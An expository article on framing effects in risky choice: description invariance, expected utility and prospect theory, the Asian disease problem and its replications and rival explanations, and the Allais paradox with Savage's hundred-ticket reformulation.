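# How the description and partitioning of outcomes change human judgements of risk

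## What it means to describe the same risk in different ways

The study of decisions under risk concerns how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they don't know which of several outcomes an action will have. Most theories in the field assume that the wording of such a choice makes no difference. From the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published many cases in which it did. A *framing effect* is a change in choice or judgement caused only by a change in description. Related effects occur when a list splits one outcome into several entries or merges several into one. To tell whether only the description has changed, we need exact terms for the parts of a risk, which a small example can define.

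### One lottery in four wordings

A player tosses a fair coin twice. The player ends up $500 richer if the first toss lands heads and $300 richer if it lands tails. The second toss doesn't affect the money. An organiser could describe this game in any of four ways.

| Wording | Paid beforehand | What the player reads | Where the player ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | $300 | 50%: gain $200; 50%: gain nothing | 50%: 300 + 200 = $500; 50%: 300 + 0 = $300 |
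| Losses | $500 | 50%: lose nothing; 50%: lose $200 | 50%: 500 − 0 = $500; 50%: 500 − 200 = $300 |
| Coalesced | nothing | 50%: $500; 50%: $300 | 50%: $500; 50%: $300 |
| Split | nothing | 25%: $500; 25%: $500; 50%: $300 | 25% + 25% = 50%: $500; 50%: $300 |

The last column is the same in every row. The gain and loss wordings differ in the starting point the reader counts from, while the coalesced and split wordings differ in how many entries the list has. An organiser could combine the two changes, for instance by listing the $200 gain twice.

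A *lottery* is an option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities; "gamble" and "prospect" mean the same thing. A *state* is one of the mutually exclusive ways the world may turn out, and it determines the outcome of every option. Here the two tosses make four states: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. A *partition* divides all the possibilities into non-overlapping states or events. "Heads first" and "tails first" form one partition of the game. The split wording uses a finer one, made up of "heads-heads", "heads-tails" and "tails first".

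*Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (Birnbaum, 2004) defines a *branch* as a probability and its outcome, shown to the participant as a separate item. A lottery is in *coalesced form* when branches with the same outcome have been combined into one and their probabilities added. It is in *split form* when two or more branches have the same outcome. Birnbaum points out that a lottery has only one coalesced form but many split forms. For example, the 50% chance of $500 could also be shown as a 40% chance of $500 and a 10% chance of $500.

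*Description invariance* requires that a preference not change when only the description of the options changes. Someone who would take a sure $400 over the coin game in one wording should do so in all four.

Lottery A has *stochastic dominance* over lottery B if, for every amount, A gives at least as high a chance of paying that amount or more, and for at least one amount a higher chance. Suppose a rival game pays $490 after heads-tails and otherwise matches the coin game. Both games give a 100% chance of at least $300 and a 50% chance of at least $490, but the chance of at least $500 is 50% in the original and 25% in the rival, so the original dominates. The comparison uses only amounts and probabilities, so a game that paid $510 on tails and $300 on heads would dominate the original too, even though it pays less whenever the coin lands heads.

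All of this assumes that the problem states the probabilities. Decision theorists call this *risk*, and they speak of *uncertainty* when the chooser has to judge the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a choice under uncertainty. The prizes depended on how far the Dow Jones index would move between that day's close and the next, and no one told the managers how likely each movement was. Under uncertainty, listing the possibilities differently can change the probabilities people assign to them, as happens with fault trees (diagrams of the ways a system can fail), whereas the probability in the coin game stays at 50% however the outcomes are listed.

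### Why expected utility gives one answer to all four

The standard theory of rational choice under risk assigns each final outcome x a utility u(x), a number for how much the chooser values it, and ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The coalesced wording has an expected utility of 0.5u(500) + 0.5u(300), leaving out the player's other wealth, which is the same throughout. The split wording gives 0.25u(500) + 0.25u(500) + 0.5u(300), and the first two terms add up to 0.5u(500). The gain and loss wordings require working out the final amounts before applying u, and 300 + 200 and 500 − 0 both equal 500. With the square root as the utility function, the answer is about 19.8 in every row of the table. No choice of u could make the rows differ, because the formula uses only final amounts and their total probabilities, which are the same in each row. Tversky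 and Kahneman remark in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that invariance is so basic to models of this type that theorists assume it without saying so and seldom state it as an axiom to test.

Expected utility allows for different attitudes to risk. The expected value of the coin game, the average of its outcomes weighted by probability, is $400. Under the square-root function, a sure $400 has a utility of 20, slightly more than the game's 19.8, so this player would take the sure money. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), call it *risk averse* to prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with an equal or higher expected value, and *risk seeking* to reject a sure outcome for a gamble with an equal or lower one. In their example, most people prefer $800 for certain to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. Most people also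 prefer an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $800, although the gamble costs $50 more on average.

When attitudes to risk reverse between gains and losses, people's choices can violate invariance, because the same final amounts can often be described as either. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1986. They asked 126 people to imagine themselves $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. They asked another 128 to imagine themselves $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; only 36% took the sure loss. In final amounts, both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $500 or $300. Expected utility theory permits either choice, but a person must make the same one in both questions. The $200 difference in imagined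 starting wealth does not explain the shift, since further questions showed that changes in wealth of that size had little or no effect on choices.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky had published their alternative, *prospect theory*, in 1979. It describes how people do choose and makes no claim about how they should. Outcomes enter the theory as gains and losses from a *reference point*, often what the person has now, though the wording of a problem can move it. A *value function* v then gives each gain or loss its subjective worth. The function has three properties:

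- Each further dollar gained adds less value than the one before.
- Each further dollar lost likewise hurts less than the one before.
- The curve is steeper for losses than for gains, so that losing $100 hurts more than gaining $100 pleases.

Each extra dollar gained adds less to how good a gain feels, which favours a sure gain over a gamble. For losses, the same effect favours the gamble, because losing $200 feels less than twice as bad as losing $100.

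Probabilities change too. The theory multiplies each value by a *decision weight* π(p), which is a function of the stated probability but is not itself a probability. Impossible events have weight 0 and certain ones weight 1. In between, people overweight low probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones, so a step from 95% to 100% counts for more than a step from 30% to 35%. A simple lottery with outcomes x and y then has the value

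π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

with a small adjustment when every outcome is a gain or every outcome is a loss.

*Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* (Birnbaum and Navarrete, 1998) restates the curves that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted to real choices. They are v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and a weighting function that turns a probability of 0.5 into about 0.42 and one of 0.25 into about 0.29. In the gain wording of the coin game, the sure $100 then scores about 58 and the even chance of $200 scores 0.42 × 106, or about 45, so the sure gain scores higher. If the same curves hold for losses with the sign reversed, the sure loss scores about −58 and the gamble about −45, so the gamble scores higher. A steeper curve for losses multiplies both loss figures by the same factor, so the gamble still scores higher. The theory therefore predicts the majority choice in both wordings.

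The split wording is also a problem for it. Suppose the reader sees the $200 gain on two branches of 25% each. The two weights of 0.29 add up to 0.58, which raises the gamble's value from about 45 to about 62. The gamble now beats the sure $100, so on these curves, writing the same gain on two lines would be enough to reverse the choice.

Kahneman and Tversky kept this consequence out of the 1979 theory with an *editing* stage, in which people simplify the options before evaluating them. They cancel components that the options share, drop an option when they see that another dominates it, and merge branches with equal outcomes by adding the probabilities. Two 25% branches with the same outcome therefore become one 50% branch before the weights apply, and the split form has the same value as the coalesced one. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people do this merging in their heads, and an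 experimenter can test that assumption by showing people both forms.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman replaced the separate weights with cumulative ones. The new version applies the weighting function to the chance of getting at least a given amount, and each branch's weight is the amount it adds to the result. In the split wording, the two $200 branches get weights of 0.29 and 0.13, which add up to the same 0.42 as before. Splitting therefore makes no difference, with or without editing, and the theory never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that, as a result, cumulative prospect theory can no longer explain why people sometimes choose dominated lotteries.

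### The 1986 thesis: obeyed when easy to see

In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman rank four principles behind expected utility by how hard they are to give up. The weakest is *cancellation*, the principle that a state that yields the same outcome whatever one chooses should not affect the choice. Transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) is harder to give up, followed by dominance and then invariance. Many theorists had already dropped cancellation in response to choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, and some had also dropped transitivity, hoping that a weaker theory of rational choice would fit behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman argue that dominance and invariance cannot be dropped in the same way, because nobody would accept a theory of rational choice without them. Yet people violate both, so they conclude that no single theory can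 state how people should choose and also describe accurately how they do.

The violations have a pattern. People obey invariance and dominance when they can easily see that the principle applies, and often break them when they cannot. A pair of simultaneous decisions gives the cleanest evidence. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to pick one option from each pair:

- Decision 1: a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
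- Decision 2: a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

In the first decision 84% took the sure gain, and in the second 87% took the gamble. Overall, 73% chose this combination and only 3% chose the opposite one. The popular combination gives a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The unpopular one gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Kahneman and Tversky showed 86 people the two combined lotteries, all of them chose the better one. Students who played a smaller version for real money showed the same pattern as in the original pair of decisions. Merging branches is another way to hide dominance, as in the lotteries on coloured marbles discussed below.

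Kahneman and Tversky describe two ways people could avoid such errors. They could convert every version of a problem to one standard form before choosing, for instance by combining simultaneous decisions and counting total wealth, but that takes more arithmetic than most people do unprompted. Or they could choose by expected value alone, which would rule out any aversion to risk.

Tversky and Kahneman admit that they have no formal theory of framing, and without one there is some danger of calling a problem transparent just because people answered it correctly. Birnbaum and Navarrete later defined transparent dominance in a way that doesn't depend on people's answers. Under their definition, dominance is transparent when two lotteries are identical except that one has a higher outcome for the same event and probability, or when they have the same outcomes but one gives a higher chance of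 a better outcome.

### Redescribing and redefining

Rewording a question can change which event it is about. The probability that the player wins the coin game is 50% if "win" means getting the $500, but 100% if it means ending up richer than before. Someone who gives both answers is correct and shows no framing effect, because the two questions are about different events. New information also changes the problem, so a player who learns that the coin is bent has good reason to reconsider their choice.

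Other cases are harder to classify. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, considers a basketball player who is described as having either made 40% of his shots or missed 60%. People rate him higher when the description gives the shots he made. But some of them may read the figures as minimums and so imagine two different players, since one who made at least 40% could be better than one who missed at least 60%. Fisher holds that a person violates the principle only if the two descriptions, as the person understands them at the time, refer to the same object, or if the difference the person imagines between the objects would not justify different evaluations.

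Even when the figures are exact, the choice of wording can convey information. Speakers tend to say "made" when the player did well compared with others and "missed" when he did badly, and listeners pick this up. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two senses of "equivalent". Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is, and *information equivalent* if both give the listener the same information relevant to the choice. Only information equivalence, the stricter sense, makes it irrational to respond differently to the two descriptions. The descriptions of the coin game might not meet this standard, because an organiser who speaks of losing $200 from $500 may give the impression that $500 is the normal result.

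Tversky and Kahneman proposed settling such disputes by asking whether the chooser, on reflection, would regard the two versions as the same problem. If so, the versions should lead to the same choice even without that reflection. Fisher doubts that this test settles the matter, because comparing two wordings side by side is a different task from evaluating one alone. People may interpret a number differently in the two tasks without noticing.

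A further objection applies even if the descriptions are equivalent in every sense. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a reasonable person may have no settled preference between two options, just as someone may think a hat is worth somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact maximum price. If the wording then tips the choice, neither choice is necessarily bad. McKenzie and colleagues also note that a person who goes by expected value alone is indifferent between options of equal expected value, and so may pick either one however they are worded. This reasoning applies to the sure $400 and the coin game, but it does not justify the popular combination in the pair of simultaneous decisions, which leaves the chooser $10 worse off in every case.

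## The disease problem: lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) introduced the framing problem that psychologists have studied most. Readers imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. They chose between two programmes for fighting it, and were told to treat the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read about lives saved and the other about lives lost.

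| Version | Programme | Stated consequences | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| | B | 1/3 probability: 600 saved; 2/3 probability: no one saved | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| | D | 1/3 probability: nobody dies; 2/3 probability: 600 die | 78% |

Many articles call this the "Asian disease problem", because the original text described the disease as Asian.

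Programmes A and C have the same outcome, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble, and all four programmes save 200 people on average. As with the $300 and $500 questions, a reader may prefer the certainty or the gamble, but should have the same preference in both versions. Each person in the experiment read only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have chosen the sure programme about equally often. If both groups represent the same population, at least half of that population (72% + 78% − 100%) would choose A in the first version and D in the second.

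### Deriving the reversal from prospect theory

In prospect theory's terms, "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so that 200 survivors are a gain, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so that 400 deaths are a loss. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, writes the two comparisons as v(200) against ⅓v(600) and v(−400) against ⅔v(−600), with the value of zero set at zero. The curve used for the coin game, together with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, gives the four programmes these scores:

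- A: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- B: ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ ⅓ × 279 ≈ 93
- C: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 195 ≈ −439
- D: ⅔ × (−2.25 × 279) ≈ −418

A beats B, and D beats C. The reversal comes only from the curvature of the value function. If the function were straight on each side of zero, A and B would tie at 200, and C and D would tie at −900.

Decision weights make the prediction less symmetrical. The weighting function used for the coin game turns a probability of 1/3 into a weight of about 0.34 and one of 2/3 into about 0.51. The value of B therefore hardly changes, while that of D improves from −418 to about −321 if the same function holds for losses. So the theory predicts a stronger preference for the gamble among losses than for the certainty among gains. The original results only just fit this, with 78% choosing the gamble among losses and 72% the certainty among gains. Later data fit it less well.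 Kühberger reports a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) of more than 40 experiments on problems like this one, in which 63% chose the sure gain and 59% chose the risky loss. The cumulative version of the theory also predicts that the pattern will reverse when the probabilities are low, with people gambling on gains and avoiding risk on losses, but the same meta-analysis found no such reversal.

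Kühberger raises the more basic difficulty that prospect theory, taken literally, predicts that everyone will choose A over B and D over C. It doesn't explain the quarter or so who choose otherwise. Expected utility theory doesn't predict how much people's choices will vary either. Researchers usually test the results against an even split and treat an uneven split as support for prospect theory, but a test against the 100% that prospect theory predicts would reject that theory too. In 2023 Huizenga and colleagues formalized four models of the effect and compared them on the same choices. Most people's choices fitted a mixture of models better than any single one.

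### How well the effect has held up

Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, covered many kinds of framing experiments, with more than 200 effect sizes from about 30,000 people. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.31, meaning a difference between groups of 0.31 standard deviations. Journals tend to favour significant results, which inflates such averages, so Steiger and Kühberger extended the analysis in 2018 and corrected for this bias. The corrected figure was higher, at 0.52, and Kühberger concludes that publication bias has not inflated the effects reported in the framing literature.

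The Many Labs project of 2014 offers better evidence because it included every sample, whatever the result. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, report that its data on the disease problem came from 6,344 people in 36 samples from ten countries, with a d of 0.62. Kühberger gives 0.60, which he translates into the difference between a 36% and a 64% share. Tversky and Kahneman's original effect was much larger. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, notes that the 99% confidence interval from Many Labs runs from 53% to 67% of its size.

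The effect also occurs in problems that don't involve a disease or the number 600. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, animal lives, crops or money), the amounts at stake, the probabilities and the layout, and the wording still shifted choices by about 26 percentage points on average.

The largest samples come from a survey that about 150 researchers ran online in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, analysed the answers of 102,830 people and found the effect in all 49 countries, with an average size of 0.612 on Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. The original effect was about 1.05 on the same measure, so the effect in this survey was a little under 60% as large, much as in Many Labs. Rachev and colleagues compared 88,181 responses from the same survey directly with the Many Labs data.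 They concluded that the effect was larger than in ordinary times, and stronger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. Because both analyses use the same survey, they count as a single replication. The survey recruited through social media, and nearly three quarters of Rachev and colleagues' sample were women.

One pandemic replication failed. In the autumn of 2020 Gaines asked 1,000 Americans to imagine setting pandemic policy for their own state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. The share choosing the sure option differed by only about 5 points between the two wordings, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about three to one. Gaines had expected a realistic choice to make people think harder. Yet respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a gap of about 20 points, closer to the original result,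 though they were too few for the gap to be statistically significant. His wording also differed from the original. It said that "200 of those 600 people" would be saved, which makes the other 400 hard to overlook. Gaines doubts that this explains much, because the biggest departure from the 1981 results came in the deaths version. His result was an outlier when he compared it with 11 other estimates from 2020, most of which were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, though none was as large as the original.

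### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The description of Programme A gives the outcome for 200 people and leaves out the other 400. In everyday talk a number often means a minimum, so a shopper with $50 can truthfully say yes when a friend asks whether they have $20. The psychologist David Mandel argues that many readers interpret the sure programmes this way, understanding that A saves *at least* 200 people and C leaves *at least* 400 dead.

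Suppose a reader therefore expects 250 survivors under A and 450 deaths under C. The gambles don't allow a similar reinterpretation, because their two probabilities already add up to 1, so B and D still save 200 people on average. A is then better than B by 50 lives, and C is worse than D by 50. Someone who wants to save the most lives on average should pick A and D, which are the popular choices, so on this reading there is no framing effect in the strict sense.

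Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when it was described by lives saved and 26% when it was described by deaths. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But each condition had only about 38 people, and the fall was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" included. They also report results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses the word in a classroom version every year. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

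In a further experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number. The standard effect appeared among those who took it as a minimum but not among those who took it as exact. This supports his explanation, but the support is limited because people sorted themselves into the two groups, and those who read numbers loosely may differ from the others in further ways. The original text also told everyone to treat the estimates as exact. Ambiguity probably adds to the effect for some readers, but Simmons and Nelson's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that ambiguity produces the whole effect.

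### "Some saved" against "perhaps none saved"

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's *fuzzy-trace theory* (1991) holds that people form a *gist*, a simple summary of what the figures amount to, alongside the exact figures, and prefer to decide by the simplest gist that separates the options. The gist of programme A is "some people are saved", and the gist of B is "some are saved or none are saved". Saving some is better than saving none, so people prefer A. In the other version, the gist of the sure option is "some die" and the gist of the gamble is "some die or none die", so people prefer the gamble because it offers a chance that no one dies.

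This explanation doesn't need curves or weights, and it makes a prediction that prospect theory contradicts. If an experimenter deletes the words about a 2/3 probability that no one is saved, B's description mentions only a 1/3 probability of saving 600. Prospect theory gives the deleted outcome a value of zero, so the effect should stay the same. In gist terms, both programmes now amount to "some saved", so the effect should disappear. If the experimenter instead leaves only the 2/3 probability that no one is saved, the choice is between "some saved" and "none saved", and the effect should grow. Prospect theory also predicts a large effect in this case, so only the first deletion separates the two theories.

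Reyna's group, Zhou and colleagues (2021, *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*) and others have tested these deletions many times. The effect typically vanished after the first deletion and grew after the second.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports the most complete test. An option's description can give only the good part of its outcome, only the bad part, or both. Three possible descriptions for each of two options, in two frames, make 18 combinations, and DeKay tested them all with 1,697 American adults. Each person was given one combination and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Five pairings matter most here, and the examples use the numbers from the 1981 problem.

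| What the options state | Chose the gamble, gain version | Chose the gamble, loss version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 points |
| Gamble without its zero outcome (⅓ chance 600 saved; ⅔ chance 600 die) | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 points |
| Gamble with only its zero outcome (⅔ chance none saved; ⅓ chance none die) | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 points |
| Sure option stated by its other half (400 not saved; 200 do not die) | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 points |
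| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 points |

Deleting the zero outcome removed the effect and even slightly reversed it, which prospect theory cannot explain without an extra assumption about how people fill in missing words. The results with the standard wording are also hard for the theory to explain. Describing the outcomes as losses changed how many people gambled, but slightly more than half still took the sure option, whereas in 1981 the majority gambled.

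These deletions do not separate fuzzy-trace theory from the "at least" reading. If both A and the shortened B give minimums, each could turn out better than stated, so neither gains an advantage. DeKay shows that in all 18 combinations, the simplest way of scoring the "at least" account gives the same predictions as a model based on how positive or negative each description is. One result does count against the "at least" account, because the missing half of the gamble influenced choices nearly twice as much as the missing half of the sure option, whereas Mandel had found that fewer people read incomplete gambles as minimums. Other experimenters have trained participants to fill in the missing halves before choosing. DeKay concludes from the research as a whole that one-sided ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but doesn't seem necessary.

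Both accounts predict no effect in the last row, where the description is complete. A complete description leaves nothing to read as a minimum, and in gist terms the comparisons cancel out because the sure option now also includes people who are not saved. Several earlier experiments had found no effect, but DeKay found a gap of about 10 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. The earlier experiments usually had fewer than 100 people in this comparison, so they could easily have missed a gap of that size. DeKay's sample was more educated than the American public, and he warns that children or people in other countries may respond differently. The small size of the gap is also a problem for prospect theory. If the words "saved" and "die" set the reference point, they should do so just as well in a complete description, yet the effect was less than half its usual size.

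DeKay's preferred explanation modifies an idea of Tombu and Mandel, in which a description scores +1 if it gives only good news, −1 if it gives only bad news and 0 if it gives both, and people lean towards the option with the higher score. In the standard problem the gamble scores 0, while the sure option scores +1 in the gain version and −1 in the loss version. If both options were described completely, they would score 0 and there would be no effect. DeKay adds that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no one will be saved", and estimates from the data that it scores about −0.23 instead of −1. The complete sure option in the gain version then scores the average of +1 and −0.23, which is +0.39, and its counterpart in the loss version scores −0.39. The predicted effect is therefore 39% of the standard one. The observed effect was 42% of the standard one, a gap of 9.9 points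 compared with 23.7.

The match is weaker evidence for the model because DeKay fitted the number to the same choices and had not preregistered this version of the model. But when he applied the same number to data from his earlier experiment with Dou, the model again did better than its fuzzy-trace rivals and left no effect unexplained.

Fuzzy-trace theory and DeKay's model both imply that people violate description invariance. Readers see the same figures in both versions, but they choose based on a simpler impression that changes with the wording. This does not mean that gist is a bad guide in general. In fuzzy-trace theory, people can also compare amounts as more or less, or as exact numbers, but neither comparison settles the disease problem because the averages are equal. For the same reason, a reader who falls back on "some is better than none" saves no fewer people on average.

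The word "some" also creates a complication. The gamble may save all 600 people, and "some are saved" is a fair summary of that outcome only if "some" can mean "some and possibly all". With that meaning, the same summary of programme A allows for more than 200 survivors. The gist would then include a little of the "at least" reading, and the reader would no longer see the two versions as quite equivalent.

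### What the choice of words may tell the reader

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie explain the effect by how speakers choose their words. As with the basketball shots, speakers tend to describe a thing by a property that is higher than they expected. So an official who announces that 200 people will be saved suggests that 200 is a good result, or that the official favours the programme, while one who announces that 400 will die suggests the opposite. A reader who takes this into account is using evidence about the programmes, and the different choices need no further justification.

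Some results fit the explanation that people take a hint from a speaker's one-sided sentence. Kühberger and Gradl asked people in 2013 to evaluate each option on its own. Kühberger reports that the wording changed how people rated the sure option but had little effect on the gamble. This fits because the gamble's description states both its good and bad sides. The 10-point gap between complete descriptions is also compatible with the explanation, because one version is still worded in terms of saving and the other in terms of dying. But the "at least" reading and DeKay's model also predict Kühberger and Gradl's result, and DeKay did not test whether his participants drew any inference about a speaker.

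The account fits the disease problem less neatly than it fits the basketball shots. Readers of the problem already know the baseline of 600 deaths, so they have less to infer. Because 400 deaths are *fewer* than that, a speaker with the habit that Sher and McKenzie describe would have had little reason to choose the word "die". Sher and McKenzie could answer that readers pick up the speaker's attitude rather than a forecast. A direct test would be to tell readers that a coin toss had selected the wording. Kühberger points out that two frames are fully equivalent only under this kind of random selection, which experiments seldom mention to participants. If readers are responding to a hint in the wording, the effect should shrink once they know that there is no hint, and anyone who still follows the wording is making an error.

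Research on animals suggests that something besides communication can produce framing effects. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002), whose experiment Kühberger describes, trained some starlings to expect one food pellet and others to expect seven. The birds then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. These options were gains for the birds used to one pellet and losses for those used to seven, and the birds showed an effect comparable to the human one. Other researchers have found similar effects in bonobos, chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and rats. The experimenters gave these animals no hints, but they used experience to change what the animals expected, which is a bigger change than replacing "saved" with "die". The results support the idea of a reference point, but they cannot show that a change of wording is enough to move it.

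### Errors in the laboratory and mistakes outside it

Kühberger concludes that framing research does not show people to be irrational, and that the effect reflects how communication normally works. This goes further than the evidence, because his argument rests largely on readers filling gaps or taking hints, and the effect persisted both when the word "exactly" was added and when the descriptions were complete, though with complete descriptions it was less than half as large.

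McKenzie and colleagues point out that people who break a rational norm in an experiment (an *error*, in their terms) don't necessarily decide badly in ordinary life (a *mistake*). They also note that framing effects on attitudes to risk change when the text gives percentages of lives instead of numbers. An effect that depends on such details in the laboratory may not carry over to other settings.

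Experts show the effect too. In a passage that Gaines quotes, Kahneman recalled that Tversky had found it among public-health officials, who responded to the inconsistency in their answers with "embarrassed silence". Published figures from a medical problem give firmer evidence. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982) in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. When these figures were given as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation. When they were given as death rates, with 10 deaths against none during treatment, 44% did. The difference was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Both treatments were described with the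 same kind of figures, so if people read the numbers as minimums, that would affect both treatments alike and could not easily explain the shift.

Those physicians were still answering a questionnaire. When Kühberger and colleagues paid people real money in 2002, they found the standard effect with larger sums, but with small sums people mostly took the gamble in either wording. No experiment can use real lives to test the disease problem. In the pandemic survey, which comes closest, Rachev and colleagues also asked people whether they were following the safety rules, and found no relation between the framing effect and what people reported doing. They point out that the disease problem involves a single choice about strangers with known probabilities, whereas people in the pandemic had to make repeated choices, mostly for themselves, without being told the probabilities.

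## The Allais choices rewritten as a table of numbered tickets

In May 1952 the economist Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage spoke at a symposium in Paris on the theory of risk. Savage presented axioms from which expected utility theory follows, and Allais argued against the theory. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that Allais put two imaginary choices to Savage over lunch, and that Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. *Reconsidering the common ratio effect* (Schmidt and Seidl, 2014) quotes Allais as recalling that he asked roughly 20 questions and that every answer conflicted with the theory.

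Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, gives the two choices in dollars.

| | Option | Chances |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| | Gamble 2 | 10%: $2,500,000; 89%: $500,000; 1%: nothing |
| Situation 2 | Gamble 3 | 11%: $500,000; 89%: nothing |
| | Gamble 4 | 10%: $2,500,000; 90%: nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as Savage did at first. In Situation 1 they don't think the chance of a very large fortune makes up for even a small risk of missing out on a large one. In Situation 2 the chances of winning are nearly equal, so they choose the bigger prize.

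### No utility function fits both answers

If someone who maximises expected utility prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.89u(500,000) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0).

If the same person prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(500,000) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

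0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(500,000).

This is the earlier inequality reversed, so no utility function allows both preferences. Risk aversion can't reconcile them, because the proof makes no assumption about the shape of u. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $500,000 has a utility of 1, Gamble 1 is better only if winning $2,500,000 has a utility below 1.1, and Gamble 4 is better only if that utility is above 1.1.

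Prospect theory can fit both answers because it gives unequal weight to equal increases in probability. On the weighting curve used for the coin game, raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009. With that curve, the cumulative version of the theory predicts the common answers if a person values $2,500,000 between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $500,000. Splitting makes no difference in that version, so it predicts the same answers when the lotteries are shown in split form.

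### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage imagined drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets and listed what each gamble would pay.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In the last column, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same amount, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Without that column, the two situations are identical. Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble he has chosen, so he should think only about tickets 1 to 11. In both situations, he is then choosing between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found he preferred the sure $500,000, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

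This is the principle of cancellation, which Savage supports with his *sure-thing principle*. A businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy it without knowing who will win. The principle rules out choosing both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 but doesn't determine which choice to change. Someone who would rather have the ten chances in eleven should keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

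Savage wrote that in changing his answer he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to the original pair. He granted that in one sense a preference cannot be mistaken, but gave an example of a sense in which it can. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. He then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

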